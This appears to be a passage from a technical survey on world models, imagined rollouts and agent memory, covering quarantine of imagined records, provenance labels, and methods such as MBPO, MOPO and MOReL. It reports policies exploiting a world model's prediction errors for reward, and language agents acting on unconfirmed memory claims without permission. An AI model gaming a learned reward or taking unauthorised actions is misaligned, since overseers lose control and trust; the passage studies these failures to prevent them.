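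Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, built such a loop for a robot arm with two real tasks, placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. One round works like this:

1. People and an existing policy operate the real arm, and the researchers record both successes and near misses.
2. A video world model trains on the recordings and learns to predict the next frames and whether the attempt succeeds.
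3. The policy practises inside the world model, which also supplies the reward.
4. The improved policy runs on the real arm, and its successes and failures join the recordings for the next round.

In step 3 the world model scores its own rollouts, so the policy can exploit the model's errors. This happened in the first round, when the policy learned to move in front of the cube because the world model predicted that movement badly. Step 4 added the real results to the training data, and the next round's policy pushed more precisely.

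On the cup task, the real success rate rose from 13.3 per cent to 36.7 per cent after one round and 50.0 per cent after two. On the cube task, it rose from 26.7 per cent to 40.0 per cent and then 53.3 per cent. The base and first-round figures come from 30 physical trials each. If the second-round figures also do, each task gained only four successes from the first round to the second, which could easily be chance. The overall rise on the cup task, from four successes to 15, is more convincing. But the researchers didn't compare the second round with one that added the same number of real recordings from some other policy, so they didn't measure the benefit of feeding back the policy's own mistakes.

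Each round also begins by resetting the world model to a version trained in simulation and the policy to its state before reinforcement learning. Flaws learned in one round therefore can't carry over in the weights, although they can influence which recordings the next round trains on.

The workshop paper *SelfEvoWM* describes a loop with less real feedback. It retrieves real starting scenes from DROID, a collection of robot recordings, and uses Ctrl-World to imagine new tasks from them. A vision-language model acts as a critic, checking the resulting videos for physical errors. Where it finds a weakness, the system builds a conventional simulation of the situation and trains the world model on the results. Real data therefore determine where a rollout starts, but the corrections come from a physics simulator. The paper reports early problems rather than a finished benchmark. These include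 faulty contact between objects and a critic whose verdicts changed with the wording of the question and the camera angle. Because of that inconsistency, the critic could miss the errors it is supposed to find.

Some systems keep only part of a rollout. *EVO-WAM* (2026) trains models that predict video and robot actions together. Each of its four rounds produces up to 2,800 candidate rollouts. It adds the verified opening stretches to those from earlier rounds, which limits the damage from errors later in a rollout. However, the main evaluation uses the same scene configurations as the self-training, so it gives little evidence about performance in new scenes.

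### Gains that leave the errors in place

After several rounds, a policy may do better and its imagined results may match reality more closely, even though the world model still makes the same mistakes. The policy may have moved away from the situations the model gets wrong.

Suppose the robot can reach the plate by pushing the cup or by lifting it. The world model's predicted failure rate is off by 70 percentage points for pushes and by 2 for lifts. If the robot uses each method half the time, the average error over its own attempts is 36 points. Practice in the world model teaches it to push only 5 per cent of the time, and the average error falls to 5.4 points even though the world model hasn't changed. Real success may also rise if the robot is better at lifting, but the robot has still lost a useful option and will be stuck when a cup has no handle.

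Retraining the world model on the policy's own attempts also brings the hot stove effect into the training data. In World-VLA-Loop, the new recordings included the useless move in front of the cube because the flawed model had led the policy to make it, but they would have contained few examples of a good approach that the model had wrongly ruled out.

A developer can tell the two explanations apart by testing every version of the world model on a fixed set of real actions, including ones the policy no longer chooses. Liu and colleagues report that predicted and real outcomes agreed 90 per cent of the time for the cup and 84 per cent for the cube when judged from the video, but they don't report these rates for each round. Their evidence that the second world model handles the cube better consists of example videos and the policy's improved results.

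### Dream rehearsal

Training on imagined data can also restore a skill an agent has lost. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on four small grid-world tasks in sequence. The agents kept every past experience in a replay buffer but still got worse at one of the earlier tasks. The policy had lost the skill, but the world model's predicted reward still separated success from other steps about as well as it had when the task was new.

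Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the policy on rollouts that began from recorded states of the lost task. In one version, the policy imitated the highest-scoring quarter of its imagined attempts. This restored the skill in all three training runs, raising real scores from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92, and from 0.66 to 0.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same frozen model failed in all three. Neither version used new interaction with the environment.

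This is good evidence against a blanket rule that agents shouldn't learn from their own imagination. It is also consistent with the argument that rollouts add no information about the world, because the rollouts transferred to the policy information that the world model already had. Real replay had kept the world model accurate, and it never trained on its own output, so the feedback loop in the cup example did not occur.

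Grading the attempts proved difficult. In one task the agent must cross a gap in a wall of lava, and nearly all imagined attempts ended within the 15-step rollout. The first scoring rule went on counting predicted value after the imagined episode was over. As a result, 10 to 38 per cent of the attempts that the policy imitated had walked into the lava. An attempted fix made the scores almost perfectly wrong on longer tasks, because attempts that wandered about with a high predicted value outranked attempts that reached the goal. The final rule first adds up the reward that the attempt collects before it ends:

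*R = Σ γᵗ pₜ rₜ*

Here *rₜ* is the predicted reward at step *t* and *pₜ* is the probability that the episode is still running. The score is then:

*score = 10 × [1 if R > 0.3, otherwise 0] + R + γᴴ p_H V(s_H)*

The last term is the estimated value of the state at the end of the rollout, *H* steps ahead. The bonus of 10 ranks any attempt that earns a reward in imagination above one that is only predicted to earn a reward later. The rule still depends on the world model's predictions of reward and termination, which were accurate here.

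When the agents rehearsed old tasks this way while learning new ones, all three runs retained all four tasks, and three further runs retained eight. With replay alone, no run retained all four. Imitating successful real episodes from the buffer also worked in every run, though average performance on the hardest task was lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.82. The experiments used only small grid worlds and three runs per condition. The results also depend on the stored real experience, because without replay the world model's representation of the old task was overwritten too.

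## Keeping imagined records separate from real ones

Nijjer's dream rehearsal worked partly because the world model kept training only on real experience. An agent that stores real and imagined experience together without labels loses that protection. A hundred imagined pushes can then outweigh ten real ones, as in the pooled spill count, and the model's error can grow with each round of retraining.

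Quarantine prevents this mixing. For every rollout the agent saves, it works like this:

1. The program that runs the world model labels the record at creation with its source, the model's version, the starting state and any real evidence for the prediction.
2. The program stores the record apart from real experience.
3. It restricts what other parts of the agent can do with the record.
4. It promotes the claim only after the claim passes a check named on the label.
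5. If that check later proves faulty, it withdraws everything derived from the record.

A rollout has to be labeled as imagined when it is created, because a saved rollout has the same format as real experience and a later reader may be unable to tell them apart. Naming the check for a claim in advance stops the agent from later choosing whichever check the claim passes.

### One imagined spill

The kitchen robot's world model, now in its third version, predicts that a push will tip the blue cup. The program saves the prediction with this label:

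| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A 10 cm push to the left at normal speed tips the blue cup |
| Source | Rollout |
| World model | Version 3 |
| Starting state | Camera frame from 9:14, cup full of water, wooden table |
| Real evidence | Twelve recorded pushes of other mugs, none of this cup |
| Check required | Ten real pushes with water in the cup |
| Status | Quarantined |

The planner and the training program can't retrieve this record. A scheduler can, but only to choose the next experiment. The robot might also avoid pushing the cup until the check is done, but that restriction needs a deadline. Without one, the quarantined record would still control the robot's behaviour, and a false alarm would last as long as it does in ordinary memory.

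Pushing a cup of water stops being worthwhile when the chance of a spill exceeds about 27 per cent, so the check requires the whole 95 per cent interval for the spill rate to lie above that threshold. Seven of the ten real pushes tip the cup, which gives an interval of 40 to 89 per cent, so the claim passes. The program adds a new record of the seven spills, with links to the camera recordings. It leaves the original rollout labelled as a rollout, because the model still produced it. The agent uses the new record to derive a planning rule (go round the blue cup) and to generate practice rollouts for training version 8 of the policy.

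A week later, someone wiping the table finds dried jam where the cup had stood. The jam had held the base in place while the gripper pushed higher up, so the check had only tested pushing a cup on a sticky table. The program follows the links and withdraws the planning rule and the practice rollouts. It keeps the record of the seven spills, because they happened, but now applies it only to sticky tables.

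The policy is harder to fix because it has already trained on the practice rollouts, so the developer has to return to version 7 or retrain. On the clean table, one push in ten tips the cup. That result is too uncertain to show whether pushing is worthwhile, so the original prediction goes back into quarantine until the robot has made more pushes.

### How summaries lose the source

When a language model condenses an agent's history, a step called memory consolidation, it can drop a note's source as easily as its hedges. The instructions for this step usually ask for brief, self-contained facts, so the model may cut a phrase like "a rollout by version 3 predicted that". A note about an imagined spill may then be identical to a note about a real one.

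Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often notes lose this kind of information. They studied the memory of language agents in general, and their test cases involve no world models or rollouts. They also asked whether a claim's source entitles the agent to act on it, not whether the claim is true.

The test uses 350 pairs of conversation histories built from 50 airline, retail and telecom dialogues. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as "the user lives in Seattle". In one, the user states it directly. In the other, it comes from a less authoritative source, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never confirms it. A later task requires the information but doesn't repeat it, so the agent has to rely on its notes. The agent should act on the claim only if the user stated it.

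The tests paired each of seven language models with each of seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned at least some unconfirmed claims into notes that sounded more authoritative than their source. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, kept none of the 350 unconfirmed claims.

On average, the models kept 17.8 per cent of unconfirmed claims in their notes but dropped the qualification that mattered. The rate would probably have been much higher if they hadn't left out 74.0 per cent of the claims altogether, since about two-thirds of the claims they kept lost that qualification. With one basic set of instructions, marking the claim so that the model had to keep it raised the rate from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent of all cases. Further instructions to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty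 and any endorsement cut it to 9.9 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made notes and counted how often they took the action that depended on the claim.

| Note given to the agent | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
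| Claim with a correct permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the wording and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the agents acted equally often whether or not they had permission. The general warning made them act less often, but they were no better at distinguishing permitted actions from forbidden ones. Stating the source in the sentence helped only a little, which suggests that a note saying "might tip, according to a rollout" would be weak protection. The separate label worked far better, but not for every model. GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1 per cent of cases when a bare claim carried the correct label. Keeping quarantined records out of the prompt is safer, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a label.

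In a test of the whole process, a language model identified the message that best supported each note, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent) to none, while completed permitted tasks went from 139 to 140. The researchers had used some of those cases to choose the models. On 70 cases held back from that choice, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to 0, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

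Rollouts should be easier to label, since the program that generates them can mark them as imagined when it creates them. Notes that combine several sources are harder. Zhan and colleagues tried giving every note the most restrictive label required for any source in the whole history. This cut unauthorised actions to 5.1 per cent, but it cut permitted actions to the same level. In the kitchen, the same rule would quarantine all of a day's real pushes if that day's log contained a single rollout. Each note's label therefore has to be based on that note's own sources.

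### An unsupported lesson in Hippo

Even a record of real experience can contain a lesson that the experience doesn't support. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a memory system for language agents. The system runs eight attempts at a task, compares them and writes a lesson for later tasks.

One task on the code-hosting site GitLab, part of the WebArena benchmark, asked which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. The correct answer was "N/A", because there were none. In an early version of the system, the model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer. It wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold, but did not base the lesson on a verified way of checking whether any did. The system retrieved this lesson for three related tasks, and the agent answered "N/A" to each, although the correct answers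 named repositories. The agent failed all three tasks in all eight attempts.

A later version produced a lesson that described the search itself: open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The same three tasks then succeeded in all eight attempts, as did a fourth related task.

Song and colleagues added a new filter to exclude attempts that had reached the right answer by luck. They caution that they also stopped showing the correct answer to the model that wrote the lessons. Because they did both at once, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. They add that the comparison doesn't evaluate the current version of Hippo.

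Lucky successes seem to be a source of bad lessons. Of 7,937 WebArena attempts that the benchmark accepted as correct, Hippo's judge, a language model, flagged 412 as lucky, and 345 of those had given no final answer. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts on which both reached the same clear verdict. A source label wouldn't have caught these, since they were real attempts that the benchmark had marked correct.

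Hippo also provides some evidence on how to correct a memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 64.2 per cent of WebArena tasks without memory and 72.9 per cent when the system replaced outdated lessons by deleting whole entries and adding new ones. When the system could repeatedly rewrite existing entries, the agent completed 54.6 per cent, well below its rate without memory. The comparison doesn't measure how much source information the rewriting removed, but it is another reason to leave old records intact and add corrections as new ones.

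### Rules for promotion and withdrawal

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that controls what an agent may assert about itself, its user and people they know. Every record has a type, such as observed event, attributed report, recorded belief or hypothesis, and links to the records it depends on. A record that depends on a hypothesis or an unverified source cannot become an observation.

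In this scheme, the imagined spill would always remain a hypothesis, and the real pushes would be recorded as a new observation. The link between them could say only that the rollout prompted the test. If the program listed the rollout as evidence for the seven spills, the rule would prevent those spills from being recorded as an observation.

The links also prevent the agent from counting one source several times. If *R(u)* is the set of accepted original sources behind record *u*, two records *u* and *v* are independent only when:

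*R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅*

Two records can corroborate each other only if each traces back to at least one accepted source and they share none. A hundred rollouts from version 3 of a world model can't corroborate one another, because they all trace back to the same model and training data.

The system uses the same links to withdraw support. A claim stays supported if at least one complete set of evidence for it remains. For example, the rule to go round the blue cup could remain valid after the jam was discovered if a person had separately reported that the cup tips easily and the designer's policy accepts such a report as sufficient.

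He and Yu tested a prototype on 24 cases they wrote by hand. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe claims and let through all five supported ones, while a rule that used only source tags released 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. The gap is large, but the cases test the same distinctions that the design adds. The test didn't include a language model or retrieval system. The prototype also doesn't trace dependencies through a full graph of records, which would be necessary for withdrawing records from a large memory.

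A result can also be sound when the agent stores it and stop applying later. Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CORTEX*, let an agent reuse a past solution unchanged only if all of these conditions hold:

- the same sources and rules still apply, in the same versions
- the relevant tools haven't changed
- the current date falls within the period the solution covers
- the agent still trusts whatever verified the solution
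- the task type and every fact that decided the result are the same

Otherwise the agent has to either adapt the solution and check each affected step, work out a new solution, or ask for help. When a source changes, CORTEX challenges every solution that depended on it. Those solutions stay in the history, but the agent can't treat them as current until they pass a new check.

In the cup example, the deciding facts would include the state of the table, so a clean table wouldn't match a sticky one. But CORTEX can compare only the conditions in its records, and the robot's label listed a wooden table and nothing about jam.

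Keerthana and Gupta tested the reuse rules on 1,000 invented people, 500 affected by changes to clinical recommendations and 500 by changes to insurance coverage. The program gave the expected answer every time, but those answers came from the same reading of the rules, so this mainly shows that the program was consistent. Removing individual safeguards was more informative. Without expiry dates, the program was right in 409 clinical cases and 399 coverage cases. When it could retrieve a mixture of old and new versions, it was right in only 279 and 259, respectively.

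Those tests used fixed rules rather than a language model. A pilot with real model calls had only four test cases, and a single direct call answered all four correctly without CORTEX. Keerthana and Gupta acknowledge that a verifier can misread a source in the same way as the component it checks.

### Removing records after training

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, use "release" in a different sense. Their system trains a language model on an agent's stored experience, then decides which records the agent no longer needs to retrieve. For each skill, it compares the trained model working without the records and the original model working with them. It releases the records only if the skill contributed training examples and:

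*A_W − A_M ≥ δ* and *A_W > α*

*A_W* is the trained model's score on questions set aside for this purpose, and *A_M* is the original model's score. The margin *δ* can be negative, which allows a small loss, and *α* sets a minimum standard.

Yang and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Three of five skills passed, and the system archived 331 of 600 records. The table shows results on separate test questions. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

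| Policy | Records still retrievable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records | 600 | 71.1 |
| Release after the check | 269 | 70.9 |
| Release the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Release immediately after training | 13 | 66.8 |

The comparison with random selection shows that the check identified removable records better than chance. The check tests whether the model has learned the behaviour well enough to do without those records, but Yang and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish factual reliability.

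This kind of release could make matters worse for imagined experience. If the robot trains on the false spill and then archives the record, the label is archived too, but the habit the robot learned remains in its policy. Passing an ENGRAM check therefore shouldn't count as a reason to promote a record out of quarantine.

### An offline container for dreams

*Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (Cheung, 2026) describes the design closest to a quarantine store for imagined material, intended for companion chatbots. Between conversations, a chatbot would generate strange stories, called dreams, from abstract summaries of past interactions. Every dream would carry a permanent tag, and a filter would stop the chatbot from retrieving it during a conversation. The system would delete dreams after 7 to 14 days. A similar time limit would give the robot's pending spill prediction the deadline it needs.

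Dreams could still influence behaviour indirectly. If a pattern appeared in at least three dreams, the system could turn it into a small change in the chatbot's conversational strategy. The change would start at 10 to 30 per cent of the weight of existing behaviour, and the system could shift any one setting by no more than 0.2. Reviewers could use a log to trace and reverse the change.

Repetition is a poor test, though, because a world model that predicts spills 80 per cent of the time would produce three in about four rollouts. Cheung reduces the harm by keeping these changes out of the chatbot's factual knowledge, but the kitchen robot needs its rollouts to predict facts about cups.

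Cheung's evaluations use synthetic interactions and indirect measures. One measured the share of poetic words in answers to 40 open-ended questions. The share rose from 2.71 to 8.55 per cent when the model was instructed to dream and run at a higher temperature, which made its output more random. Cheung says this measures a change in language rather than a functional improvement. It also doesn't test whether the barrier keeps the dreams separate from real records.

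### What a label leaves open

A label records where a claim came from, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Hippo's bad lesson came from real attempts, and the spills on the sticky table were real too. Many imagined rollouts, though, will be right, especially for cups and pushes that the training data cover well. He and Yu's formal model also treats support and truth separately, so a claim can be false with support or true without it.

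Quarantine limits errors to fewer parts of the agent and makes them easier to trace, but it doesn't make the world model more accurate. If a developer discovers that version 3 of the model has the friction wrong, they can use the labels to list every record it produced. They then have to recheck the correct predictions along with the wrong ones, because both have the same label.

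## Limiting the weight of imagined data by length, share and uncertainty

Quarantine holds a rollout back until it passes a check, but many agents train on far more rollouts than anyone could check individually. The alternative is to use them unchecked and limit the harm wrong ones can do. A designer can shorten the rollouts, reduce their share of the training data, subtract a penalty from their rewards or discard the doubtful ones. The last two options need an estimate of where the world model is wrong, which usually comes from networks trained on the same data as the world model.

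### Shorter rollouts

A short rollout gives errors less time to grow. The one-millimetre error that could grow to 44 centimetres over 40 steps stays within about 6 millimetres over five. But the robot can't fetch a plate in five steps.

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*, gets round this by starting rollouts partway through real attempts:

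1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every step.
2. The world model trains on those real steps only.
3. The program picks a stored state at random and runs the model for *k* steps from there, with the current policy choosing the actions. It does this many times.
4. The policy trains on the imagined steps, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

In the kitchen, one rollout might begin with the gripper beside the cup and another with the gripper above the plate. Each lasts only a moment, but together they cover the whole task. Janner and colleagues point out that Dyna's one-step predictions are the special case *k* = 1.

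They also derived a lower bound on the policy's real return. After combining two of its terms, it is:

*real return ≥ return estimated with k-step rollouts − 2r_max × [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ) ]*

Here *r_max* is the largest reward, and *ε_π* measures how far the policy has changed since it collected the starting states. *ε_m* is the model's average one-step error in the situations that the new policy reaches, taken at the time step where that average is largest. As rollouts get longer, the first term in the brackets shrinks because more of the estimate reflects what the new policy would do, while the second term grows because each imagined step adds model error.

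Going from no imagined steps to one changes the bracket by (*ε_m* − *ε_π*)/(1 − γ), so the first step helps only if the model's error, *ε_m*, is smaller than the change in the policy, *ε_π*. With γ = 0.9 and *ε_π* = 0.1, the best length under the bound is 22 steps for a model error of 0.01 and 7 steps for an error of 0.05. For errors above 0.1, the best length is zero.

An earlier version of the bound always gave that last answer, because it assumed that the model's error under the new policy could be as large as its error under the old one plus 2*ε_π*, a sum that is always more than *ε_π*. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grows in practice. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tested the model on each later policy. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training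 data, and this result justified using the model.

The bound remains loose. In the 22-step case, it subtracts about 6.4 times the largest reward, and no policy can earn more than 10 times that reward. The bound explains why an intermediate length can be best, but a designer still has to find that length by experiment.

The 2019 MBPO experiments used simulated robots, and the model received their joint positions and speeds directly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened imagined rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a standard method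 without a world model, did after 3 million.

Model exploitation was also mild. The Hopper policy's returns in the model correlated strongly with its returns in the real environment, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. Janner and colleagues suggest that short rollouts give the policy fewer chances to rely on the model's mistakes.

Shortening a rollout doesn't remove an error in its first step, though. The kitchen robot's world model has the friction wrong, so it predicts that the cup will tip as soon as the gripper pushes it. A one-step rollout contains that mistake just as a forty-step one does. The safe horizon discussed earlier doesn't correct it either, because the horizon only limits how far ahead returns count.

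### A smaller share

The next option is to control how much of the training data is imagined. In the pooled spill count, 100 rollouts with 80 spills swamped ten real pushes with one spill. Suppose each rollout counts as *w* of a real push. The estimated chance of a spill is then:

*(1 + 80w) / (10 + 100w)*

If each rollout counts as much as a real push (*w* = 1), the estimate is 74 per cent. It falls to 45 per cent with *w* = 0.1 and to 16 per cent with *w* = 0.01. Pushing a cup of water is worthwhile only if the estimate is below about 27 per cent, so each rollout has to count for less than about a thirtieth of a real push.

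If the agent generates 10,000 rollouts instead of 100, the same weight of one thirtieth is far too much. Fixing the imagined data's total share is safer than fixing the weight of each item. If *s* is that share, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.7*s*, however many rollouts there are, and it stays below 27 per cent when *s* is less than about a quarter. Calculating this limit requires knowing how wrong the model is, so in practice designers tune the share instead. Janner and colleagues credit Kalweit and Boedecker with doing so in 2017.

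Published descriptions of the same algorithm can differ on the share of imagined data. In Janner and colleagues' pseudocode, the policy updates use only imagined steps, while real data train the world model and supply the starting states. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe the same algorithm as using both real and imagined data in its updates. Anyone who reuses such a method should check which version the code implements.

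A fixed share also treats all rollouts alike. The robot may predict very well how familiar mugs behave but do badly with wet trays, and a cap strict enough for the trays would waste good predictions about the mugs.

### How disagreement measures uncertainty

To treat them differently, the agent needs some sign of which predictions to doubt. The usual one is ensemble disagreement. The designer trains several models on the same data from different random starting weights, gives them all the same state and action, and measures how far apart their predictions are. For *K* models with predictions *f₁* to *f_K* and an average prediction *f̄*, a common formula is:

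*u(s, a) = Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² / (K − 1)*

Suppose five models predict that a push will slide a familiar mug 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 centimetres across a dry table. The variance *u* is 0.025, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 centimetres. For a mug on a wet tray, they predict 4, 9, 12, 15 and 20 centimetres, and the standard deviation is about 6 centimetres. The models agree about the dry table because the recordings they were trained on contain many dry tables. The recordings contain no wet trays, so each model's prediction for the tray depends largely on its starting weights.

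The spread of the models' predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, and chance in the environment should affect it less. If a cup on a rough patch tips over in half of all pushes, well-trained models should all come to predict a 50 per cent chance of tipping, so their predictions agree even though none of them can predict whether the next push will tip the cup.

Disagreement is useful to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If *y* is what really happens, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

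*average of (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_k − f̄)²*

The first part is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the disagreement between the models (up to the choice of dividing by *K* or *K* − 1). Comparing the models with one another gives no information about the first part. If all five models have the friction wrong and predict spill rates of 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81 per cent, their standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, while their average is 70 points from the truth. Training more models on the same recordings would give a more precise estimate of the standard deviation but would not reveal the 70-point error.

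### Penalising the reward

MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no chance to correct the model by acting. It changes the reward for each imagined step to:

*r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)*

where *u* estimates the world model's error and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot has to choose between pushing a cup of coffee aside and going round it. Five models put the chance of a spill at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 per cent. Their average is 4 per cent and their standard deviation, used here as *u*, is 0.032. The real chance is 10 per cent. All the models know the route round the cup well. With *λ* = 5:

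| | Push the cup | Go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined return | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty *u* | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Penalised return | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Real return | −0.34 | 0.20 |

Once *λ* exceeds about 3.6, the penalty makes the robot go round the cup instead of pushing it. The penalised return for the push, 0.14, is still much too high, so the penalty has corrected the robot's choice but not the forecast.

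Yu and colleagues prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. Each prediction error puts the imagined rollout in a slightly wrong next state, which changes the remaining return by at most a constant times the size of the error. Adding up these limits over the rollout shows that the penalised return never exceeds the real one, provided that *u* is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and *λ* is large enough. If rewards are no larger than *r_max*, *λ* = γ*r_max*/(1 − γ) is large enough.

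For any policy π, the policy that MOPO learns then satisfies:

*real return of the learned policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ × total discounted uncertainty along π's rollouts*

It should therefore do about as well as any policy that keeps to situations the model predicts well. The coffee example violates the first condition, because the true error (0.06) is larger than the disagreement (0.032). Meeting the second condition would require *λ* = 90, which would give the push a penalised return of about −2.5. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of *u* has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the user to choose *λ*.

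Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and MOPO uses the largest predicted spread as *u*. This is different from disagreement between the networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties that way. MOPO can therefore penalise predictions about a cup balanced on its rim, whose fall is hard to predict even with plenty of data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Lu and colleagues with adding ensemble-based estimates to MOPO in 2022.

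MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from three simulated robots. In another test, MOPO had to teach a simulated two-legged cheetah to jump while running, using recordings of it learning to run. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt. The penalty therefore left the policy some freedom to go beyond the recordings.

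A more recent version is designed for physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains a world model on recorded data and subtracts a penalty for the model's epistemic uncertainty from the reward for each imagined transition. It trains the policy with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Stopping or discarding rollouts

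A large enough imagined reward can outweigh a penalty. Excluding unfamiliar situations prevents this. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A rollout that enters an unknown combination moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step.

In the theory, a combination counts as known only if the designer can guarantee that the model's error there is small. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the rule MOReL uses in practice, which treats a combination as unknown if the largest gap between any two ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, the push on the dry table is known because its largest gap is 0.4 centimetres, while the push on the wet tray is unknown because its largest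 gap is 16 centimetres.

According to Yu and colleagues, one advantage of their softer penalty is that a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Under MOReL, the first unknown step ends the useful part of the rollout. MOReL was still best or tied for best on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

A rollout can be stopped without adding a penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout when it enters a flagged region and gives no reward after that. This discourages the policy from entering the region only if it could expect positive reward elsewhere. If every alternative has a negative expected return, stopping for zero is the better option.

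Other methods keep only some imagined steps. Masked Model-based Actor-Critic (M2AC), from 2020, uses the model's uncertainty to select which predictions to train on. Infoprop, which Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the error accumulating along a rollout and stops the rollout when that error gets too large.

At the 2026 AAAI conference, Liu, Peng and colleagues presented a filter for whole rollouts in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. They added five small networks to DreamerV3, each trained to predict a compressed version of the next camera image, and measured their disagreement with the variance formula above. The filter works in two stages:

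1. It keeps a running average *μₜ* and standard deviation *σₜ* of the disagreement at each step *t* of a rollout. It flags a state if *uₜ* > *μₜ* + 2*σₜ*.
2. It discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states carry a flag. In a 16-step rollout, that means four.

Each step needs its own threshold because disagreement rose with depth on all four benchmarks. A single threshold would mostly penalise rollouts for being long. In a driving simulator, the version with separate thresholds outperformed one that pooled all the steps.

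The method also uses the same five networks to encourage exploration. It adds a multiple of their disagreement to the reward, whereas MOPO subtracts one, so the policy seeks out states where the networks disagree, and the filter removes rollouts that stay in those states too long. In the driving simulator, the method raised the average reward from 375 for DreamerV3 to 476, and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. The measure of crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, roughly in proportion to the distance.

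Each half of the method beat DreamerV3 when used alone, so the filter seems to contribute. The other results are for both halves together, and Liu and colleagues chose several of the tests because DreamerV3 did poorly on them. Five networks worked better than three, but using seven or ten added little further improvement.

The filter's thresholds are relative, so it removes only rollouts that look unusual compared with other rollouts of the same model. If the model has the friction wrong everywhere and its five networks all make the same error, no state stands out and the filter keeps every imagined spill.

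### Rollouts that drift back to familiar ground

All the methods that use disagreement assume that it stays high when a rollout has gone wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two variants of the recurrent state-space model, one with continuous and one with categorical internal states. This type of latent world model, used in Dreamer up to version 3, carries a compressed memory of the past from step to step.

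The tests used four simulated control tasks, in which the agent has to swing up a pole on a cart or make a cheetah, hopper or walker move. The researchers trained each variant five times on each task, with a different random seed and a million environment steps each time. Alongside each world model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state.

They then ran 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model. They selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement in these rollouts as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, then ran ten more rollouts from each.

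To measure the error in these rollouts, the researchers trained a decoder that turns the latent state into the positions of the robot's body parts. Training it had a negligible effect on how well the agents learned. For each rollout, they carried out the same actions in the simulator from the same starting point and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

Disagreement stayed low and steady in rollouts from familiar starting points, even as the position error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the same low level, while the error did not fall. After the first steps, an agent looking at the disagreement would have seen little difference between a good rollout and a bad one.

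Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region towards which rollouts tend to move wherever they begin. When they plotted the latent states in two dimensions, rollouts from unfamiliar points bent towards paths common in training. In the kitchen, a rollout might begin with a tall glass leaning on a wet tray, and several steps later the model may be predicting the motion of an upright mug on a dry table. The five networks' predictions agree, and each one-step prediction may even be right for a mug, but the model has wrongly replaced the glass with a mug.

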